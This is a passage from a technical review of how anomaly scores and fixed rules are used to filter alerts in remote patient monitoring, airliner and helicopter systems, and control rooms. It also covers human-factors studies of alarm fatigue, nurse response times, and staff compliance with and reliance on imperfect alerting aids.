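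The researchers then calculated how many alerts the recordings would have produced under three sets of rules. With simple limits, the median was 74 alerts per patient per day. Removing artefacts lowered it to 67. Adding rules about how severe a reading was and how long it lasted lowered it to 5. For blood oxygen, the rules were:

| Blood oxygen | Time before an alert |
|---|---|
| 92% or lower | 60 minutes |
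| 88% or lower | 10 minutes |
| 85% or lower | 5 minutes |
| 80% or lower | 1 minute |

A heart rate above 130 beats a minute triggered an alert only if it lasted 30 minutes, so a rate of 140 for 25 minutes would not trigger one. The researchers also used only the highest oxygen reading in each five-minute window, to limit the effect of movement, so a severe drop lasting four minutes could be lost before the rules were applied.

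The artefact step had made little difference, which suggests that most of the removed alerts came from readings that were probably real but too mild or too brief to meet the rules, although the software may have missed some artefacts. Many were surely nuisance alerts, because people with COPD can live with low oxygen levels for years. But deciding whether a filter should remove such alerts requires medical judgement, which better signal processing can't replace.

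The study did not measure whether the rules kept the alerts that warned of real deterioration. Fourteen patients had a serious adverse event within 30 days, but only three had one during monitoring or within a day of its end. In the 24 hours before those three events, the simple limits would have produced 17, 22 and 34 alerts. Filtering would have reduced these to 0, 3 and 8, leaving one patient with no alert in the 24 hours before the event.

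The one-in-three figure comes from only three patients, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. It is also unclear whether the original alerts were useful warnings. All three patients had fewer alerts than the median of 74 a day, so a nurse counting alerts would have thought them healthier than most. Sigvardt and colleagues say they can't conclude from their data whether filtering keeps clinically relevant signals.

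### A personal autoencoder

Fixed limits work poorly for some patients, and an autoencoder could in principle learn what is normal for each person. *Soft Transducer for Patient's Vitals Telemonitoring with Deep Learning-Based Personalized Anomaly Detection* (Arpaia, Crauso and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, one built for people at risk of high blood pressure. A wearable sensor measures heart rate and blood oxygen, and an LSTM autoencoder reconstructs the readings. The system raises alerts but does not remove any: if the reconstruction's mean absolute error exceeds a threshold, a phone app warns the patient and the doctor.

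The researchers first trained the network on public data from 50 people aged 26 to 35, 40 of them men. The published test counts are hard to interpret because they include 72 "positive" readings and three "negative" ones, although the researchers report only two anomalies in the test data. "Positive" therefore probably means normal.

If so, the reported true positive rate of 94% is the share of normal readings that the system accepted, and the system missed one of the three abnormal readings. A program that called every reading normal would have been right 96% of the time, compared with 93% for the autoencoder.

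Five volunteers then used the system twice a day for 30 days. To obtain abnormal readings, the researchers stressed them, for example with a short run. They retrained the network for each person on 48 readings and tested it on 12. It detected every labelled anomaly, but none of these was caused by illness.

The test gives little evidence of how the score would work as an alert filter. A high heart rate after a run is a typical nuisance alert, which a home filter should remove. But this network gave such readings high scores, so a filter that discarded low scores would keep them.

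After one calibration with a cuff, the system estimates blood pressure from heart rate, blood oxygen, age and whether the person has diabetes. If someone's blood pressure fell while their heart rate and blood oxygen stayed the same, neither the estimate nor the reconstruction error would change.

### Using the patient's circumstances

Another way to recognise a false alert is to look at its circumstances instead of the signal. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (Arora, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) sorts the causes of false alarms into four groups: data, devices, the environment and human knowledge. A badly placed sensor, a weak battery or a patient's movement can suggest that an alarm is false.

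Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020), in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, calculated a "false alarm probability" from four clues: the state of the sensor's battery, the condition of its contact with the skin, whether the patient has moved to another place, and whether they have changed position in bed. Each clue has the same weight, so an alarm with two of them gets 50%. If the probability is 75% or more, the software shows it to staff with the alarm.

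The researchers chose the 75% cut-off arbitrarily and did not check how often alarms scoring 75% were false, so the score isn't the kind of probability the cost rule needs. They tested the software on four simulated intensive care patients with random temperatures and heart rates. It gave one alarm for a temperature of 42°C a false alarm probability of 100%. A patient with a dangerous fever can also turn over in bed while the battery is weak, so these clues can't rule out a real event.

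Fernandes and colleagues conclude that their method does not compromise safety because it never stops an alarm. This reasoning is sound when the figure only labels alarms, but it would not apply if a hospital used the figure to discard them.

Misro and colleagues propose going further with Veritas-RPM, which would discard some alerts from existing home-monitoring systems. One component gathers sensor readings, health records and patients' reports, and labels each item with its source. Another detects abnormal values. A third sends each alert to one or more of six specialist programs, which cover loose probes, movement, fast heart rates, slow heart rates, COPD and changes during sleep. A final component combines their results and either discards the alert or sends it to staff.

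The tags keep values that a language model has inferred out of the decision to discard an alert, so an invented fact should not hide a real emergency. The specialist programs apply fixed medical rules. One treats an oxygen level of 86% or more as acceptable for a patient with documented COPD. The company behind the system keeps the full rules private, and the published code contains only placeholders, so outside researchers can't check them.

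The researchers tested the system on 98 artificial cases, all false alerts. It discarded 82 of them (83.7%) and sent the other 16 to staff. It discarded every case that clearly belonged to loose probes, movement, COPD, slow heart rates or sleep, though there were only two slow heart rate cases and three sleep cases. Most of the errors came when the specialist programs disagreed. The system sent staff all three alerts that involved both a loose probe and a medical condition, which is a safer mistake than discarding a real alert.

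None of the 98 cases was a real emergency, so the test could not measure how often the system would discard real alerts. A program that discarded every alert would have scored 100%. The researchers also admit that the test was circular, because they generated the cases from the same categories of false alert that the system was built to recognise.

They plan a further test on 200 real cases from the National Health Service. The main target is to send staff at least 40% fewer false alerts than a single language model does. The other stated targets concern speed and conflicts between the specialist programs. None of the targets limits the share of real alerts that the system may discard.

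## Are pilots' alerts filtered by anomaly scores?

No aircraft system, trial or patent seems to use an autoencoder's score to remove an alert before pilots see it, although an obscure patent or an unpublished company project could be an exception. Cockpit systems do hold back many alerts, but they use fixed rules that engineers wrote. The autoencoders that researchers have proposed for pilots raise extra alerts or correct faulty readings. Filters that use anomaly scores do exist on the ground, where maintenance staff have more time to decide what to do.

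### Alert levels and fixed rules

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airliners to sort alerts by urgency. The levels in the table come from the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), and the Airbus signals from *Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck* (Berman, Kochan and colleagues, 2017), a NASA study of five airliner types.

| Level | What the pilots must do | Closest signal on an Airbus A320 |
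|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice and respond immediately | Red, with a repeating chime |
| Caution | Notice immediately, respond afterwards | Amber, with a single chime |
| Advisory | Notice, and perhaps respond afterwards | Amber, with no sound |

The same rule requires designers to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts, so a new airliner needs a way to filter them. Berman and colleagues distinguish between inhibiting and suppressing an alert. Inhibition holds back a valid alert, for example because it would distract the pilots during take-off. Suppression stops an alert when the system classifies the data behind it as invalid, as happened to the stall warning on Air France flight 447.

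Alerting systems also merge alerts. When an engine fails, the generators and hydraulic pumps it drives stop working too, and each could raise its own alert. Some aircraft show a single "engine failure" message instead. Pilots lose little information this way, unless one of those parts has also failed for a separate reason.

### One alert through a take-off

Air-conditioning units known as packs supply air to an airliner's cabin. AviationHunt's *21 Air Conditioning*, a list of A320 alerts, shows that an overheating pack normally sets off a chime and an amber "master caution" light. The aircraft's warning computer inhibits this alert during parts of take-off and landing. If a pack overheats during take-off, the sequence is roughly this:

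1. The pilots set take-off power. The computer begins to inhibit the pack caution. During take-off it also displays the message "T.O. INHIBIT", so the pilots know that some alerts will not appear.
2. The pack overheats at 100 knots. The pilots get no chime or caution light, and they continue the take-off.
3. The aircraft lifts off and climbs, still without the alert.
4. At 1,500 feet, or two minutes after lift-off if that comes first, the inhibition ends. If the pack is still too hot, the alert appears. If it has cooled, the pilots may never learn that it overheated.

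The timings come from a pilots' forum discussion, *A320 RTO considerations* (aristoclis, 2009), and from *Rejected Take Off*, part of FlyByWire's manual for a simulated A320. The point at which inhibition starts varies between alerts and aircraft. In an example from Berman and colleagues, a pack alert is inhibited from 80 knots.

In effect, the computer delays the alert and drops it if the condition clears up, as bedside monitors with built-in delays do. But the computer does this even when the alert is certainly true. Under the cost rule, an alert that is certain to be real is worth withholding only if missing it does less harm than showing it. That is plausible for a pack caution, because two minutes without the information matter little, while a startled pilot might abandon a take-off at high speed. An autoencoder's score would not help with this decision, because it measures how unusual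 a signal is, not how harmful a distraction would be.

More serious alerts get shorter or partial inhibitions. *B737NG engine fire just below V1*, another forum discussion, quotes the Boeing 757 manual on engine fires. From the moment the pilot raises the nose, the aircraft holds back the fire bell and the master warning lights until it reaches 400 feet or 20 seconds have passed. A fire message still appears on the display during that time. If the fire is still burning when the inhibition ends, the bell sounds immediately.

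Fixed rules can also conflict with each other. The forum user aristoclis noticed that the A320 manual lists a fault in the thrust reverser, which helps slow the aircraft after landing, as a reason to abandon a fast take-off, but also shows that the computer inhibits the caution for this fault throughout the take-off. Another user replied, from memory, that the engine would drop to idle by itself, so the pilots would notice the loss of power. Whether or not that is right, a pilot found the conflict by comparing two pages of a manual, and nobody could find a similar one by reading the weights of an autoencoder.

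### Filters for traffic and terrain alerts

Some fixed filters calculate a score before they withhold an alert. The research organisation MITRE patented one for collision-avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Horizontal miss distance filter system for suppressing false resolution alerts* describes how the filter estimates the sideways distance by which the two aircraft will miss each other, once from how the range between them changes and once from the other aircraft's bearing. The filter then compares the smaller estimate with a threshold.

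Suppose the threshold is one mile and the estimates are 2 miles and 0.8 miles. The filter uses 0.8, so the alert reaches the pilot. The filter withholds an alert only if both estimates exceed the threshold, which protects against an error in one estimate but not in both. Unlike an anomaly score, the filter's score is a distance in miles, which a pilot or an inspector can check.

In *Devices And Methods For Filtering Terrain An Obstacle Anti-collision Alerts For Aircraft*, Fleury and Marty propose filtering terrain alerts by their coded level of danger. Their device also compares the aircraft's speed with the speed it is supposed to be flying. Again, the filter relies on stated quantities and limits and does not compare the flight with a learned model of normal flight.

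### Autoencoders proposed for the cockpit

In *Data-driven system health monitoring technique using autoencoder for the safety management*, Lee, Lim and Chattopadhyay (2020) trained an autoencoder to detect early signs of an aircraft upset, in which the aircraft departs from normal flight and the pilots may lose control. They used accident reports to choose the measurements most relevant to upsets. They reduced these measurements, which sensors record at different rates, to a common rate and then smoothed out noise. The autoencoder learned from recordings of past flights how aircraft normally respond, and they used statistical limits to mark responses that were too unusual.

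The system would give pilots an early alert without removing any information. The researchers tested it on recorded flights and on a real accident scenario. Success in an accident scenario shows that the score can detect a serious event, but gives little evidence of how often it would miss one. Researchers would have to test the system on many upsets before anyone could safely use a low score to silence an existing warning.

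A second system is closer to filtering. *AI for real-time tolerance to critical flight data errors in large aircraft* (Koopman and Zammit-Mangion, 2024) describes a single neural network trained to detect faulty flight data and respond to it. One part of the training uses a denoising autoencoder to rebuild the readings. The other uses reinforcement learning, in which the network tries control commands and learns from the results.

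The tests included normal flight and stalls with a partly blocked Pitot tube, the forward-facing tube that measures air pressure to find the aircraft's speed. The network detected the faulty data after an average of 2.5 seconds. It then estimated the airspeed with an average error of less than 6 feet per second (about 3.6 knots) and issued stable commands for the flight controls.

This system reports the fault and replaces the bad reading with an estimate. Replacing data can suppress an alert even though the system does not cancel alerts directly. If the network misclassified a genuine low airspeed as a sensor fault and replaced it with a normal value, a low-speed alert that relied on that value might never sound. Software that blanks out suspected artefacts in a blood-pressure signal carries a similar risk. Keeping the alert connected to the original reading would avoid the problem but bring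 back the false alerts that a blocked tube causes.

Patents also focus more on raising alerts than on removing them. George Mason University's *Improved Aircraft Safety via Machine Learning-Generated Alert Rules* (2026) describes a patented method that uses machine learning to alert pilots when the autopilot or automatic throttle behaves unexpectedly, for example by disengaging. *System and Method for Training an Autoencoder to Detect Anomalous System Behavior* (Horry, Nicklin and Mai, 2024), a BAE Systems patent application, describes training an autoencoder to detect unusual behaviour in a system.

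### Filtering alerts about helicopter gearboxes

The best example of filtering after scoring comes from helicopter maintenance. A helicopter's transmission carries power from the engines to the rotors, often through parts that have no backup. Sensors record its vibrations in flight, and software checks the data after the helicopter returns. Conventional software raises an alert when any one vibration measure crosses a fixed limit. This causes many false alerts because speed, load and temperature also affect vibration.

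Leoni, Tanelli and Palman, in *A New Comprehensive Monitoring and Diagnostic Approach for Early Detection*, tested a different system on three helicopters in service between 2015 and 2018. Each had 23 sensors monitoring 88 parts. The researchers trained separate models for each of 180 pairings of a sensor with a part. Each model averages the reconstruction error of an autoencoder with the results of four other outlier detectors, so the score is only partly a reconstruction score. Two rules then filter the high scores:

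- **Cause of the score.** The software finds the input that the autoencoder rebuilt worst. If this is a flight condition, such as airspeed, and not a vibration measure, it discards the result.
- **Persistence.** The software averages the scores for each part over seven flights. It raises an alert only if at least two of these averages exceed the threshold.

One helicopter developed a fault in its swashplate, which controls the angle of the rotor blades, and another developed a fault in a gear bearing. The system detected one fault two days before mechanics found the damage and the other three days before. Several scores on the healthy helicopter crossed the threshold, but the two rules removed them all. The false positive rates on the faulty helicopters were 0.02% and 0.03%.

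The system would seem less precise to a mechanic than those rates suggest. The alerts on the two faulty helicopters fell into seven groups. If each fault accounts for one group, a mechanic who investigated all seven would have found five to be false. That may still be a good result over four years. Leoni and colleagues do not report how many alerts there would have been without the rules, so readers cannot calculate what percentage the rules removed.

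Two faults are also too few to establish what share of faults the system would miss. A system that missed half of all faults would still catch both about one time in four.

The rules could hide some faults. The researchers treat gearbox oil temperature and pressure as flight conditions. If a failing gearbox lost oil and the pressure reading became the most unusual input, the first rule would discard the result, even though the fault caused the pressure change. Other alerts might cover this case, but a designer would need to check that they do.

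The persistence rule delays alerts about sudden faults. Suppose a part normally scores 1, the threshold is 3 and a new fault raises the score to 8. The seven-flight average after each flight with the fault would be:

| Flights with the fault | Seven-flight average | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 4 | No, only one average above 3 |
| 4 | 5 | Yes |

The helicopter would fly four times with the fault before the alert. This is acceptable if the damage grows slowly, as the researchers assume it does. The rule would be dangerous for a crack that could break a part within an hour, unless another system monitored for such cracks.

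### Engine monitoring

Rolls-Royce has more data than the helicopter researchers had. In 2026, Rolls-Royce engineers and University of Sheffield researchers tested an autoencoder on more than three years of flight records from 138 airliner engines. Ameri, Montana and colleagues describe the two-stage method in *Cloud-Enabled Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection for Gas Turbine Faults*. First, an ordinary neural network predicts an engine's temperatures, pressures and other readings from conditions such as altitude and speed. The software then subtracts these predictions from the real readings, and an autoencoder compresses the differences into a short code, z.

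The anomaly score is not the reconstruction error. It measures how far the code has moved from c, the average of the same engine's recent codes:

score = ‖z − c‖²

Training also penalises the network for giving very different codes to flights by the same engine that are close together in time. The penalty for two flights separated by a time Δt has a weight of e^(−γΔt), which falls faster when γ is larger. Slow, normal wear can therefore change the code gradually, while a sudden fault makes it jump. However, a fault that develops as slowly as normal wear might not stand out.

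With the threshold set to flag at most 2% of healthy records, the system caught 81.8% of the faults. Only 1.5% of its flags were correct, because faults were so rare. These figures imply about 37 faults in 100,000 flights. The system would catch about 30 of them, miss about seven, and flag about 2,000 healthy flights.

Under the cost rule, inspecting an average flagged flight is worthwhile if missing a fault costs more than about 67 times as much as an inspection. Both can be measured in money here because the faults affected fuel use and maintenance costs but not safety. The same 18.2% loss would be much harder to accept in a system that silenced a pilot's fire warning.

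Engines and routes also change. Ameri and colleagues estimate that only 45% of the fleet in 2024 would match the data a model was trained on in 2018. In their test, prediction errors grew over time and fell again after retraining. But the researchers had too few confirmed faults to check whether retraining also restored the share of faults the system caught. Lower prediction error means the model fits current healthy engines better, but a filter that uses it could still miss more faults than before.

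*Assessing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on helicopter engines and gives a clearer view of reconstruction scores alone. It used about 743,000 records with seven readings each, including torque, gas temperature and airspeed. The autoencoder compressed the seven readings to three numbers and learned only from normal records. Its score accounted for how errors in different readings usually occur together, and the threshold was the 85th percentile of the training scores.

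| Method | Anomalies missed | Flags that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 11.4% | 18.2% |
| Random forest with labels | 0.05% | 0.07% |

The anomalies that the autoencoder missed tended to be small changes or changes in a single reading. If a filter used this score to discard existing alerts that looked normal, it could lose similar events.

Neither result would carry over directly to daily use. About 40% of the records were anomalous, far more than in ordinary service. The figures imply that the autoencoder flagged about 13% of normal records. If only 1% of records were anomalous, about 94% of its flags would be false. The random forest's test may also have been easy, because its training and test records seem to have come from the same pool. Records from one engine can be very similar, so the forest might do worse on an engine that was not in its training data.

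### Studying recorded flights

Airline safety staff analyse recordings of completed flights to find risky patterns, such as approaches that are too fast. Conventional programs flag a flight when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Researchers have also trained neural networks called autoencoders on recorded flights, so that an analyst could start with the flights the network reconstructs worst. If the analyst only has time for 50 of 5,000 flights, this ranking acts as a filter, because the rest go unseen. A risky habit that many crews share might never reach the top of the list because it isn't unusual.

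Airbus Helicopters has tried a learned score that avoids this problem by estimating how close a helicopter is to triggering an existing alert, instead of how unusual the flight is. In *Continuous Alert Level Detection in Flight Data Time Series Using Machine Learning*, De Champeaux, Polette and colleagues trained a neural network (not an autoencoder) on the same ten flight measurements that the existing alerting system uses. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.9 means that the moment is closer to an alert than about 90% of the alert-free moments in the comparison data.

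The network had trouble learning even this imitation task, because about 95% of the recorded moments had no alert. The researchers raised the share with an alert to at least 20% in training, but in about 70% of training runs the network still began by learning to answer "no alert" every time. A network that does this is up to 80% accurate on the training data but misses every alert. The researchers could recognise the problem from the labels and restart training.

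Their score could help analysts study near misses or help engineers choose better thresholds. The original alert stays in place, so a wrong score from the network would not silence it.

### Why cockpits differ from hospitals

Hospitals have far more real events to learn from than aviation does. The VTaC collection of ICU alarms contains 1,441 real ones, while Leoni and colleagues had two faults. Mechanics usually replace aircraft parts before they fail, so researchers have few failures to study. This shortage makes autoencoders attractive because they can learn from normal flights alone, but it also makes them hard to trust as filters because engineers have too few real failures to measure how many a filter would discard.

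Pilots may also have less time. Some filters for ICU alarms can wait up to 30 seconds for more signal, but a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground might be useless by then. A cockpit filter also cannot queue a doubtful warning for later review, as a heart clinic can. Maintenance staff are in a situation closer to the clinic's, because they can compare several flights and inspect the part before deciding.

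De Champeaux and colleagues explain that certified alerting systems must follow deterministic rules that engineers can trace. A trained network can be deterministic, because it gives the same output for the same input if nobody changes it, but it is harder to trace. An engineer can explain why a pack caution is inhibited during take-off, but usually cannot explain why one weight among thousands has its value. Certification also favours fixed behaviour, and regular retraining, which Rolls-Royce uses to keep up with its fleet, would change a cockpit filter's behaviour after its approval.

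Cockpits may also have less to gain from learned filters. One manufacturer can design an aircraft's alerts as a single system, and the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) recommends testing those alerts alone and in combination through each phase of flight. An ICU bed may combine a monitor, a ventilator and several pumps, each with its own alarms. Aircraft designers also aim for what Berman and colleagues call a "dark and quiet" flight deck, with no alerts when every system is working normally, whereas the ICU beds in Drew and colleagues' study were far noisier.

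## What does filtering do to the people who receive the alerts?

Learned filters reduce the number of alerts that staff receive, as clinics that follow patients with implanted heart monitors have found. There is much less evidence that staff save as many hours as manufacturers estimate, or that the work feels easier. A nurse or pilot who takes a silent monitor to mean that all is well may also be slower to notice an emergency whose alert the filter discarded.

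### Alerts, hours and mental workload

Reducing alerts may not reduce working time or mental effort by the same amount, so each needs its own measurement. The system logs alerts, which makes them easy to count, but measuring working time requires timing people at work. For mental workload, researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and their own performance. Response times are also an indirect sign of overload.

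For learned filters, only the fall in alert counts is well established. The published savings in hours are calculated from those counts, and none of the filter results described so far measures how hard the work felt.

The closest evidence on workload comes from an experiment with adjusted monitor settings. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) put 10 registered nurses and 20 nursing assistants in a simulated ward with three mannequins. Half worked with the monitor's default settings, which produced 18 alarms, and half with settings adjusted to the patient, which produced 11. Everyone also had other tasks, such as phoning the pharmacy and entering blood results.

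The average NASA-TLX workload score was 57.6 with the default settings and 52.4 with the adjusted ones, a drop of 9%, while the number of alarms fell by 39%. It makes sense that workload fell less than alarms did, because staff still had to handle phone calls and blood results.

Participants with fewer alarms also dealt with a larger share of them, 86.7% compared with 68.9%. This doesn't establish that they answered more of the important ones. Eight alarms required action under either setting. The default group dealt with about 12 alarms on average and the other group with nine or ten, so both could have answered all eight. The percentage may have risen only because the seven alarms that disappeared were ones people tended to ignore. The drop in the share of alarms handled incorrectly, from 9.5% to 2.6%, is a more convincing benefit.

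The researchers also knew in advance which alarms needed no action and removed only those, so their result is closer to what a perfect filter might achieve than to what a real one would.

### Ranking alarms in a control room

In a larger and more recent experiment, reported in *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided the participants into four groups of 23 and analysed the results of 87. One group received unranked alarms, and another had a system that prioritised alarms and filtered out non-critical ones.

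Each participant faced three faults. The first two set off few alarms, and prioritisation made no significant difference to the error rate. The third, a cooling fault that threatened to overheat the reactor, set off a flood of alarms, and the group with prioritisation made significantly fewer errors.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. In one of the researchers' statistical models, the estimated chance of success during the flood was 52% with prioritisation and 22% without it. In the other, it was 38% with prioritisation and 31% without it.

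Amazu and colleagues describe the prioritisation group as slower to respond in this scenario. But for this fault they defined response time as roughly how long operators kept the temperature under control, so a longer time is probably better. They also report lower accuracy for the group, but they measured accuracy as a squared error, so it is unclear which group came closer to the correct setting.

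A fourth group had prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures and an AI assistant that detected faults early and suggested what to do. They recovered from the first two faults faster than people who had the same tools without the assistant, but did not make significantly fewer errors in the alarm flood. This kind of help may therefore do little in a crisis, even if it works on a quiet shift.

Participants with higher NASA-TLX scores were more likely to make errors. However, the group comparisons don't include those scores, so they can't show whether prioritisation made the work less demanding.

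### The estimate of 400 hours

Medtronic estimates that AccuRhythm, its filter for implanted heart monitors, saves clinicians about 401 hours a year for every 200 patients with a LINQ II. For the older Reveal LINQ, the estimate is 205 hours. The 401 hours are nearly a quarter of what a full-time employee works in a year, assuming 40 hours a week for 44 weeks.

The figure is a projection. In a brochure for an earlier version of the filter, Medtronic says it combined the filter's test results with a study of how long reviews take, and applied them to 16,301 LINQ II patients. The hours saved therefore depend on how many false alerts each patient produces, how many the filter removes and how long a person would have spent reviewing each one.

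For a different claim about the LINQ II, Medtronic uses a review time of 11.3 minutes per transmission. The 401 hours fit that figure well:

401 × 60 ÷ 200 ≈ 120 minutes saved per patient per year

120 ÷ 11.3 ≈ 10.6 false alerts removed per patient per year

If those 10.6 alerts are 91% of the total, the filter leaves about one false alert per patient per year. Medtronic reported the same number when it announced the results, so it probably used a figure close to 11.3 minutes.

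That review time may overestimate how long a false alert takes. It comes from observations of work on patients already known to have atrial fibrillation, whose recordings often contain real episodes that need study. A technician may dismiss an obvious artefact much faster. If each alert took five minutes, filtering would save 177 hours instead of 401.

The assumed number of alerts may also be too high. In the Scottish study by Alexander and colleagues, the filter removed 1,007 alerts from 445 patients in about a year, or 2.3 per patient. Even at 11.3 minutes each, that saves only 85 hours per 200 patients, less than half of Medtronic's estimate for the Reveal LINQ, the device nearly all of those patients had. Medtronic reports that its patients were followed for a mean of seven months, so a yearly figure also assumes that false alerts continue at the same rate.

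The estimated time saved has grown faster than the filter has improved. The earlier version removed 84% of false alerts and saved an estimated 319 hours. The newer one removes 91%, a relative gain of 8%, but the estimated saving rose by 26%. Some other input to the estimate must also have changed, such as the number of false alerts per patient or the time spent on each.

Katapadi and colleagues' comparison of 140 US clinics is independent evidence that monitors with AI produce fewer non-actionable alerts, but it adds no new evidence about how long reviews take. For a clinic with 600 patients, they estimated 5,078 such alerts a year without AI, taking 956 staff hours, and 2,110 with AI, taking 397 hours. Both estimates work out to 11.3 minutes per alert, so the researchers seem to have multiplied the number of alerts by a fixed time. The difference of 559 hours comes to 186 per 200 patients,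 less than half of Medtronic's figure.

Filtering may save time for monitoring staff rather than clinicians. In the 140-clinic comparison, technicians had dismissed the non-actionable alerts before any clinician saw them. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news outlet, describes a similar arrangement in the study of 26 US centres, where staff at the monitoring company PaceMate screened transmissions after Medtronic's network had analysed them. A filter might then reduce a contractor's workload without much changing the doctor's.

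### Do fewer alarms lead to faster responses?

If unnecessary alarms slow nurses down, a filter could help patients by speeding up the response to the alarms that remain. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia tested whether nurses do slow down by filming 36 of them over 210 hours, and reported the results in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015). The researchers timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in, after a potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was there. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

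| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Response in intensive care | Response on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model, and the raw data are less consistent. On the ward, the median response was slightly faster in the group with the most alarms (8.3 minutes) than in the group with the fewest (9.8 minutes), but its slowest responses took longer. After 80 or more alarms, a quarter of new alarms went unanswered for at least 57.6 minutes, compared with 17.8 minutes in the group with the fewest.

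The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse with several demanding patients might respond slowly however many alarms there were.

The same research group later filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours, which gave it enough data to account for several such factors. The monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable. This time the number of recent non-actionable alarms had no effect on response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Nurses with a single patient, however, responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 minutes for those with more than two. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes. They responded in 5.5 minutes if an earlier alarm from the same patient had needed intervention, and in 10.7 minutes if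 not.

Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, adds that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, so they seem to have been good at guessing which alarms mattered. Fifty alarms is a small sample, but the result is evidence against the idea that overloaded nurses ignore alarms at random.

Swedish data also suggest that staff respond fastest to the most urgent alarms and slow down less on them when alarms become more frequent. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments over two months. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe clinical alarms after a median of 132 seconds. The median for the most severe alarms rose by one second for every 128 extra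 alarms an hour, compared with one second for every 4.8 extra alarms an hour for the less severe ones.

The two busier departments had about 120 alarms an hour. If the relationship is causal, removing 100 of those would lead staff to confirm less severe alarms about 21 seconds sooner, and severe ones less than a second sooner. But confirming an alarm only means pressing a button, and the researchers could not determine which alarms were real or whether anyone then helped the patient.

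### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists distinguish compliance with an alarm, which means acting when it sounds, from reliance on it, which means not acting, or not checking, while it is silent. The distinction comes from Joachim Meyer's work. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested whether compliance and reliance are independent.

In principle, people's compliance with alerts should depend on how often the alerts are real, and their reliance on the system when it is silent should depend on how often silence means nothing is wrong. False alarms should therefore make people slower to act, while missed events should make them keep checking for themselves. False alarms may lower compliance by lowering trust, as *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, argues.

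In the example from the first section, a filter raised the share of alerts that were real from 10% to 52% but discarded one real alert in 100. A nurse would have good reason to comply with alerts more often, but slightly less reason to rely on silence, because the filter could have discarded a real alert. Experiments suggest that reliance on silence may rise anyway.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The students had to press a button if the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Some had no help with the gauge. The others had an automated aid that spoke when it detected a failure. The aid was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and both imperfect versions were right 60% of the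 time.

| Aid | Failures announced | False alarms | Response time, all failures | Response time, announced failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

False alarms sharply reduced compliance. Students with the aid prone to false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true announcement as those with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They would have responded faster with no aid at all. Misses did not reduce compliance, and students with the miss-prone aid responded to its announcements at once.

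False alarms seemed to make students rely less on the aid's silence, which was less expected. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Yet even then they were worse at the joystick task than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier simulated drone flights. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the pilots' eyes in those flights and reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' gaze towards the instruments and away from their other work.

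False alarms may have the useful side effect of keeping people checking. A filter that removes them should make staff respond faster to the remaining alerts and let them give more attention to other work when no alert is sounding. This is usually a benefit, but it becomes dangerous when the filter has discarded a real alert, because staff are then checking less than they did before.

Students with the miss-prone aid still caught 95% of the failures it missed, but the researchers had told them to expect misses, the aid missed four of every five failures, and the screen showed after each trial whether the student had been right. A nurse whose filter discards 1% of real alerts might go months without a noticeable miss, and may never learn about the ones that happen.

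### Evidence in favour of false alarms

An experiment with student pilots produced nearly the opposite result. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had 12 pilots steer with a joystick while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. The alerting system made 10 misses and 10 false alarms for every 80 aircraft. A second group of 12 used a more sensitive version, which made 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

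The second group did better at both tasks. Their average steering error was 245, compared with 274. Their d′, a standard measure of how well people tell real conflicts from safe passes, was 3.38, compared with 1.89. They sometimes responded about a second later, but the delay may have given them a clearer view of where the aircraft were going. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers have good reason to accept some extra false alarms to avoid misses, although they could not fully explain the size of the improvement.

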